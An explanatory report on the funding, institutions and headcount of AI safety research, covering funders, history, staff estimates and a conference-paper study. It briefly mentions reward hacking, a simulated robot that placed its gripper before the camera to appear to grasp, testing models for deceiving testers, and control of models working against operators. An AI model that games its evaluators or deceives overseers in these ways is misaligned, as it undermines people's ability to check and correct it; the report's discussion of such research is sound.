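# How AI safety research is funded, housed and staffed

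## What is AI safety research, and where is it done?

AI safety research is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unintended behaviour or through people's misuse of them. AI companies, universities, independent nonprofits and government institutes all do it. The field's oldest organisation dates from 2000, and most of the field's growth has come since 2020. A few philanthropists pay for most of the work outside the companies. The companies fund their own safety research from the same business that builds and sells the models.

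### Safety, capability and the ground between

Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. In 2020, for example, OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, largely to find out how much more it could do. An example of safety research is the project that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 notice *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Dietterich wanted algorithms that detect when the world has changed in a way their designers did not foresee, and that then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

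Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Safety researchers also work on misuse, because a model that does what its user intends can still cause harm, for example by writing malware for a criminal.

Definitions of AI safety research vary in breadth. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covers only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. One of its five research problems is "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, had taken a much broader view a year earlier, funding work on legal liability, employment and autonomous weapons as well as computer science. Counts of the field's people and money therefore depend a good deal on the definition used.

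The line between safety and capability is even harder to draw, because the definitions depend on what the research is *meant* to do. One example is a method that the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) published together in June 2017. It addresses the old problem that programmers tend to get a machine's goal slightly wrong when they write it down. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a system that starts by acting in a simulated world. From time to time, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. Those choices train a second program, the reward predictor, to estimate what the person would like. The first system then learns by trial and error to behave in ways the predictor scores highly.

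A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of the evaluator's time, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also tried writing a goal for the backflip by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

This work can be classed as either safety research or capabilities research. Both teams presented it as safety research and reported its failures with some care. For example, a robot told to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. But the method also made it easier to teach machines tasks that are simple to judge and hard to specify, and it reached superhuman scores in one driving game. AI companies later used the same technique to turn raw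 language models into chatbots that people would pay for. The researchers' intentions did not determine how their work was later used.

Compute is the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. A mathematician can work on alignment with a whiteboard, but experiments on large models need a lot of compute. When Anthropic, an AI company, raised $580 million in its second big funding round, it said the money would help build large-scale infrastructure for studying the safety properties of such models. Very few universities or nonprofits could raise that much.

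### Four kinds of institution

The four kinds differ in who pays, who chooses the questions, who owns the results and how much access the researchers have to the strongest models.

| | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who owns the results | Access to the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investors and customers | Company leaders and research heads | The company, which decides what to publish | Direct, including unreleased models |
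| Universities | Public agencies, foundations, private donors | Professors, within what funders will support | The university and the authors, who normally publish | Mostly the public versions, plus models anyone can download |
| Independent organisations | Mainly philanthropists | Their directors, with an eye to donors | The organisation, which usually publishes | Mostly as for universities; some testers get more by agreement |
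| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Ministers and officials | The state, which may keep findings secret | Early access to some models, largely by agreement with companies |

The most important companies here are the frontier AI companies, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few others. Their safety staff report through the ordinary chain of command. At Google DeepMind, for instance, a council concerned with extreme risks from future, more general AI works alongside the technical safety teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence, leads the council. He is an expert who co-wrote the 2017 work on human feedback, and he is also one of the people who set out to build the technology.

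Academic funding also influences what university researchers study. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford centre, long-serving member Sandberg (2024) recalls that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear discipline. The institute had none of these when it began. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and in the early years its staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

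Independent research organisations employ their own safety researchers outside companies, universities and government, so they avoid university appointment panels and company product deadlines. They still need donors, and often rely mainly on one. By July 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that directs money from a few wealthy donors. The next-largest contribution listed in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* was under $900,000.

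Government institutes test AI models or fund safety research. Their remit changes with politics. Britain and the United States each set up an "AI Safety Institute" in 2023. Both governments dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when the British body became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How the field took shape

The oldest organisation in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has changed direction more often than a university department easily could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI says that by 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its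 current name in 2013. It has since moved much of its effort to public campaigning, and it now argues that all AI development should stop until someone solves alignment.

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the donor James Martin, initially for three years. AI was only one of the subjects it studied. According to Sandberg, Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014). Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at the institute's first conference on AI in January 2011. The institute hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

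Until 2015 almost nobody could apply for a grant to do this work. That January the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and leading researchers from industry and academia signed it. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a grants programme. Most of the money was for technical research, according to an announcement by CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The Future of Life Institute invited academic and nonprofit researchers to compete for about $6 million in a first round, and promised confidential expert review like that used by American science agencies. It said that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral about purpose, and that it would fund work that was not neutral.

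Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant program. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than the original money could fund. On 1 July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) named 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million over three years. (That was the planned total; the institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.) More than a fifth of the planned total, $1.5 million, was for a research centre that Bostrom's institute would run jointly with Cambridge. Most of the other grants were small, but they brought established computer scientists into a subject that many of their colleagues thought eccentric. They also supported some younger people, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* a year later.

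That paper, written jointly by people at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, came out in June 2016. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and wanted to tie the worry to real machine learning. In August, Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016), or CHAI, under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy funded it with a five-year grant of $5,555,550, mainly to help build the field. It argued in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* that a well-funded centre at a major university would make the subject respectable and give newcomers somewhere to learn it. It gave only even odds that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

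DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams by June 2017, when they announced the human-feedback work, though the teams may have started earlier.

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. By May, Anthropic (2021) had raised $124 million and was calling itself "an AI safety and research company". It listed *Concrete Problems* and the human-feedback project among its team's earlier work. Redwood Research, an independent nonprofit, also appeared that year. MIRI's *October 2021 Newsletter* (2021) described it as a new alignment organisation that had just launched its website, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates its beginnings to 2019. Redwood therefore went public and grew in 2021 but may have started earlier.

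Governments entered the field last. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT made the subject hard for ministers to ignore.

The most recent change in the field is a rise in funding. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, raised its grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. This one funder's total for 2025 was over twenty times what the Future of Life Institute planned to give out in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes the increase to better models, which had made safety experiments more practical, so that the field now lacked funding and people more than ideas worth trying. The organisation planned to hire about 70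 staff in 2026, but warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because finding and building new organisations takes grantmakers' time.

### Why the arrangement matters

The companies that build the strongest models also employ many of the people who study those models' dangers. One reason is that the companies already have what the research requires. Someone who wants to know whether a new model will deceive its testers needs the model itself, preferably before release, along with compute for experiments and the record of how the company trained it. A second reason is that a safety researcher on staff can get a fix into the product without having to persuade an outsider to adopt it. The companies also pay far more. Coefficient Giving recruits people who could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and it does not expect to match that.

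However, the employer also profits from releasing the model, which creates a conflict of interest. It decides how much compute the safety staff get, which findings they may publish and whether anyone acts on them. Many of the staff hold shares. In 2021 Anthropic's chief executive described the goal as research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". Capability and reliability can require the same work, but they conflict when a test produces a worrying result a week before a launch.

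Outside bodies can be a check on this, but they are less separate from the companies than they appear in the table. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, invested in the same round. This doesn't prove favouritism, but some of the people paying for independent scrutiny of AI companies have also invested in one.

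The question is whether institutions that say they put safety first still do so when it conflicts with their other interests. Mission statements are poor evidence, since nearly every organisation in the field has one and they are easy to write. Budgets, staff numbers and shares of compute are better evidence, and documented decisions in which an institution had to choose between safety and another interest are the best. For a company, the other interest is usually revenue or speed. A university centre may want the approval of its faculty, a nonprofit the goodwill of its main donor, and a government institute the support of whichever minister is in office.

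## How many people work on AI safety?

No official body counts AI safety researchers. The main public estimate, made by one person, is about 1,100 people in 2025 and covers organisations that specialise in the subject. A newer study that counted conference papers instead shows much faster growth, mostly from researchers outside those organisations.

### The 2025 headcount

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work at 67 organisations doing technical AI safety research, and 500 more at 49 organisations doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the equivalent in part-time work. McAleese searched for organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then estimated the FTEs at each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. He called the final number for each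 organisation an "intuitive guess".

More than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer, and the largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, has 50. MIRI is on both lists because McAleese treats its technical research as having ended in 2024 and counts five people in its newer advocacy work.

In 2022 he had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. A total that doubles in three years grows by about 26% a year. The table compares the growth his totals imply with the rates he got by fitting lines to his data for 2010 to 2025.

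| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year implied by the totals | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
| Both | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

The fitted growth rate for technical researchers is probably too low. McAleese assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since the year it began, so his curve includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early totals and makes later growth look slower. A reader who remembered 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on extreme risks from AI that year. The curve showed about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high.

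The totals are also an unreliable measure of growth, since the 2025 list is longer partly because McAleese searched more widely. This matters most for non-technical work, where organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the FTEs in his 2025 table, nearly three times his 2022 estimate for the whole category. Some of them had grown, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, with 48 FTEs between them, were all founded before 2020 and weren't on the earlier list. I wouldn't be surprised if AI policy work had grown rapidly, but the 71% can't be taken as a measure of that growth. The fitted 30% is odd too, because it comes from a straight line, which adds the same number of people each year and so has no constant percentage growth rate.

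The technical figures are easier to believe. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs, so much of the growth is real. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by a founder at the training programme MATS, puts the growth in working researchers at 25% a year. This offers some support, but MATS also gave McAleese data for his count, so the two estimates may share errors. One of McAleese's readers guessed that capability research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, which would make safety specialists a shrinking part of the AI workforce.

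### Who the headcount misses

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have a combined 90 technical FTEs on the list, about 15% of the total. Several readers thought these numbers were too low. McAleese had estimated them mainly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams that work on safety full-time. He accepted that he might have underestimated the teams, and that including staff who spend some of their time on safety could add substantially to the count.

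A researcher at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, raised the broader objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety *organisations*. Many university researchers work on safety without using the label, and the method leaves them out. It also omits people who split their time between alignment methods and ordinary language-model research. Even CHAI, which does use the label, was listed with 10 technical FTEs, while the researcher estimated about 18. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at safety organisations as a stand-in for the number working on safety. The researcher also noticed that Chinese groups were missing. The technical table includes only one, a ten-person group at Peking University.

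Other errors make the total too high. The list counts 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. McAleese offered to lower the figure.

Another reader noticed that the estimates for past years were all higher in the 2025 version than in the 2022 one, and suggested that McAleese may keep discovering people who have been in the field for years. If that continues, by the reader's estimate, the true number is 50 to 100% higher than the 2025 count, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that his new curve automatically gives higher numbers for past years, because the old one assumed that organisations start with one person and grow. This explains part of the change. He also said he had added more organisations, which is what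 we would expect if the reader is right.

There has been no comparable public count in 2026, only looser estimates. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) says the 1,100 may be an undercount and estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. The article doesn't show how Qureshi reached that number. Todd, a co-founder of the nonprofit, has written that it commissioned newer, still unpublished estimates, and is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands.

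80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, another page from 2026, still relies on McAleese to say that the field had over a thousand people by 2025. But it also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of one course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety jobs. One provider's alumni are unlikely to make up nine-tenths of the field, so either the field is considerably larger than 1,100 people or BlueDot defines AI safety jobs broadly, or both.

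Estimates of the field's size can depend more on which jobs are included than on errors in counting them. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, from early 2023, estimated that 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It added about 800 people in "complementary roles", a low-confidence figure. Including these roles triples the estimate to about 1,200.

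### Counting papers instead

A 2026 study used conference papers rather than staff pages. It covered all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, which reject most submissions. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue the wrong goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

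| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold. Because the conferences also grew, safety's share of accepted papers rose less, about 25-fold. The classifier found only nine safety papers in 2019, so a few mistakes in that year would change the 25-fold figure a lot. The rise since 2023 is based on many more papers.

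The study also sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | What the research tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Work out what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Train models to behave as intended |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Make models resist inputs designed to fool them |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attack models to find their weaknesses |
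| Safeguards | 199 | Block harmful requests and outputs |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervise models on work that people struggle to check |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Test whether models could help cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watch models in use for signs of trouble |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Detect and study models that mislead people |
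| Seven smaller topics | 80 | Various, including policy and biological risk |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. One of the smaller topics is control, which means safely getting useful work out of a model that may be working against its operators. It has only nine papers, though McAleese lists it as the speciality of Redwood Research, one of the better-known independent organisations.

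The limitation the study stresses most is that it counts only main-conference papers, while much safety research comes out as workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. It therefore presents its results as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not as a survey of the whole field. It also describes the border between safety and neighbouring subjects as fuzzy. The researchers adjusted the classifier's instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, and published its reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. They did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because they found language models poor at judging this, so some of the 2,328 papers may have little to do with the dangers that worry safety specialists.

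### Who writes the papers

The authors then searched the safety papers' opening pages and acknowledgments for a set list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was a real connection or only a passing mention. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a real connection, as did 150 (16%) of the 954 from 2026 whose full text the authors could retrieve.

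Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, but the decline doesn't depend on them. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 retrievable papers from all years had a connection. Excluding 2026, it was about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the 2026 share is about half the average for earlier years. The search misses around 10% of connections by the authors' estimate, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 or 18%. A bigger worry is that the search finds only organisations on the list, and new ones keep appearing.

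The known organisations are still publishing more each year, but researchers elsewhere have increased their output faster, from four papers in 2019 to about 800 in 2026. These researchers are largely the people the CHAI researcher said McAleese had missed.

The two methods give such different pictures mainly because the headcount covers people who work on safety full time, while the study counts papers. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's technical headcount doubled, while the number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than fifteenfold. A doctoral student who writes one safety paper and three on other subjects adds a whole paper to the study but nothing to the headcount. A full-time researcher who publishes only on a website is included in the headcount but adds nothing to the study.

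Some of the rise in papers may also come from authors describing their work differently. The classifier used only titles and abstracts, and authors had more reason to mention safety there as the subject became respectable. Alignment training, the second-largest topic, includes work that AI companies need to make their products usable, as the history of learning from human feedback shows. Much of this research would probably exist even if nobody were worried about catastrophe.

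### How the definition changes the answer

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines safety research much more broadly, as work on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This would include a paper on helping a driverless car see in fog. Using a classifier trained on this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that about 45,000 safety-related articles were published between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number grew by 312%. The conference study found 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023.

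Most of that gap exists because ETO searched a vast collection of academic articles, while the conference study covered three venues. Comparing shares is fairer. Safety made up about 2% of AI research by ETO's definition, and a little under 1% of the conference papers from 2019 to 2023.

The wide definition also changes who seems to lead the field. The top producers on ETO's list are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with Tsinghua University in Beijing fifth. About 12% of the articles had an author at a Chinese institution, even though ETO left out work published only in Chinese.

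Research on bias and other present-day harms is the hardest to classify. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks that both aim to make AI harmless. The conference study puts ethics and fairness in a separate category and leaves them out of its safety total. McAleese's list is less consistent. It includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present-day harms, but leaves out most of the academics who study the same problems.

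## Who pays for safety research outside the AI companies?

Philanthropists pay for most safety research outside the AI companies. Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, account for more than half of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. Governments also fund some research, mainly through their own institutes. Total funding has grown very quickly, and much of the next increase may come from people who got rich by building AI.

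### The main funders

The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where researchers post projects and donors choose which to back. It warns that its numbers are often best guesses, and some of the 2026 figures are much firmer than others.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | What the 2026 figure rests on |
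|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A forecast by its staff |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate from partial announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A ceiling that covers all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | A fundraising target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Its published recommendations |
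| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| Six smaller funders | 22 | 118 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, handles most of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient's staff find and investigate grants. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes they work on. In late 2025, Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's assets at roughly $10 billion more. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. At that rate, the couple's money would last around ten years even if it stopped growing.

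The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs its "AI resilience" team, which covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants, and safety researchers had no way to apply. So the $250 million in the table is uncertain, and some will probably go to things other than AI safety research.

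Longview mostly directs other people's money. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, and it designs giving plans for donors who can spend at least $1 million a year. Astralis, a British organisation with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. The table's $100 million figure for Astralis is the amount it hoped to raise in 2026. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, so the table probably overstates its giving this year.

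The $100 million figure for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, is too high for a different reason. It is the most Macroscopic plans to give in total to AI, animal welfare, and what it calls reason and democracy. Its AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of the systems themselves.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund since it began in 2019. The fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder, and the main round came to $63.13 million, more than double the high end of the fund's forecast. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of that and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The fund's part-time evaluators recommend the grants.

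Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for academic research. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Most of its AI programme supports beneficial uses of the technology and efforts to advance it faster. It held three calls for safety proposals in 2026, but by November it hadn't announced any winners.

The largest remaining funders are Lightcone Commons and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Lightcone Commons, a joint fund that opened in July 2026, expects to give about $45 million in its first round. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps. Manifund expects AISTOF to give $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time staff member.

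Funders don't always give the money they announce. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund thinks this never happened, and the fund's website no longer mentions it.

### Why the totals for Coefficient differ

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). These totals cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and building up organisations). As late as March, Coefficient had warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

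Other totals for 2025 are higher or lower because they cover different things.

| What the total covers | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research only | $157 million |
| The AI fund, as listed in Coefficient's public database | $324 million |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million |
| The AI fund plus a second fund for catastrophic risks, from the database | $409 million |
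| Everything, including global health and animal welfare | over $1 billion |

Manifund uses the $409 million figure. This may be too high, because the second fund's name suggests it covers more than AI, but the public database also omits some grants. The database lists 189 grants from the whole AI fund in 2025, while the technical safety team alone reported more than 200. It also omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution.

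Coefficient's own series is the best guide to growth, because it appears to use one definition for all three years. But a commitment can cover several years of work, so the series doesn't measure how much research happened in each year. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Much of the billion committed in 2026 will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later.

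### How much depends on one couple

On Manifund's figures, Coefficient accounts for 54% of expected giving in 2026, down from about 72% in 2025. Some money appears in the table twice. For example, Coefficient supports the training provider BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants of its own. Removing the double counting would change Coefficient's share by only a few percentage points.

The weak estimates matter more. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has mentioned, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis each give half of what the table shows, Coefficient's share would be 65%. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of that share much more precise than between half and two-thirds.

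The couple's own share is about 56% of the table's total, slightly larger than Coefficient's. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026, and more from dozens of other donors. Moskovitz's contribution to the Survival and Flourishing Fund adds $29 million, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

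The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to be one of the larger funders that didn't depend on Moskovitz, but it now gets 46% of its main round from him. This makes the field's money less diverse than a list of 13 funders suggests. Diversity of judgement is less affected, because the fund's evaluators can back projects that Coefficient's staff would turn down.

### Has concentration narrowed the research?

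A dominant funder can narrow a field without intending to. Researchers propose what they think it will pay for, and a project it rejects may have no other source of funding.

In October 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted that year's grants from Open Philanthropy by topic. Of $28 million for technical safety, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what models can do and how they behave. Excluding evaluations, technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The author concluded that very few of the grants were directly about making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe by design.

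The 68% is a rough figure. The author spent a few hours on the work and classified most grants from their names alone. The author also made the estimate with more than two months of 2024 left, and Coefficient later gave its technical total for the year as $46 million, $18 million more than the author had counted. If none of that extra money went to evaluations, their share for the year would be about 41%, which is still large for one kind of research.

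A year later, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that better models were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF had been funding such work in the meantime. It also acknowledged that it and Good Ventures accounted for a large share of the field's philanthropy, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

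Coefficient also said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It was trying to recruit donors, which gave it a reason to choose a high number. But the claim is also awkward for Coefficient, because such opportunities would be rare if Good Ventures, its main donor, were willing to fund the best projects of every kind. Good Ventures declines some of them. For example, Coefficient said that some conservative groups working on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures.

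Many of Coefficient's best grantees also want less than half of their money to come from any one source. A dollar from a different donor can therefore let them accept one more from Good Ventures, and a shortage of other donors limits how fast they can grow.

This is a bigger problem in policy than in technical research, because politicians care who pays for the advice they get. Coefficient accepts that right-of-centre groups do better with recognisably right-of-centre donors, and European groups with European donors. In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, the policy writer Leicht complained that AI safety advocacy in Washington consisted of a handful of organisations with much the same tactics. He expected new donors to find few alternatives to these groups, and thought the groups had strong incentives to protect their position.

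The range of technical research grants has probably widened since 2024. Coefficient's 2025 request for proposals covered several research directions and helped its total funding for technical research more than triple. Among its biggest recent grants, Resolution's is for alignment research and Redwood's will support a laboratory specialising in control. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. None of these grants is mainly for evaluations. But Coefficient chose which grants to publicise, and they don't show how the whole billion is divided by topic.

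The study of conference papers suggests that the funder's preferences had limited influence. Few of the papers were about dangerous-capability evaluations, though evaluators often publish elsewhere. Most people who write safety papers don't seem to depend on the specialist funders, so the concentration of funding is mainly a risk for the independent nonprofits that rely on them.

A small group of people makes many of the important decisions for those nonprofits. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. To move faster, Coefficient now requires active sign-off on a typical grant from only one person besides the lead investigator. This helps researchers who would otherwise wait months for an answer, but it leaves fewer chances for colleagues who disagree to object. Coefficient says staff time is now the main limit on its work.

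### Donors with money in AI companies

Like Moskovitz and Tallinn, who both invested in Anthropic in 2021, other people who fund safety work also help build the AI industry. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who are speeding up the industry while spending billions to shape its effects, including to prevent catastrophic failures.

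Tuna and Moskovitz own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Forbes India estimated that their Anthropic stake was worth about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year. Tuna said this would send any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The move means the couple won't personally profit from the shares, but a weaker conflict of interest remains. If Anthropic does well, there will be more money for the causes they care about, so a grant that hurts the company could also reduce what they have to give. The amount at stake has grown, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February 2026 and its stock-market flotation in November.

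Coefficient has adopted a stricter rule for its own investments in for-profit companies working on AI safety and biosecurity. Under a policy it announced in October 2026, it will by default give the shares it receives from these investments directly to a charity that buys mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent", since neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would keep a financial interest in the companies. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

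This is a good rule, because the people who choose the AI grants don't control what happens to the shares. But it applies to equity that Coefficient receives from now on, and the couple's older and probably much larger Anthropic holding seems to fall outside it.

Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Holly Elmore, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US, had accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. A rejected application is weak evidence of such a motive, since Coefficient turns down many proposals, including ones it thinks are good.

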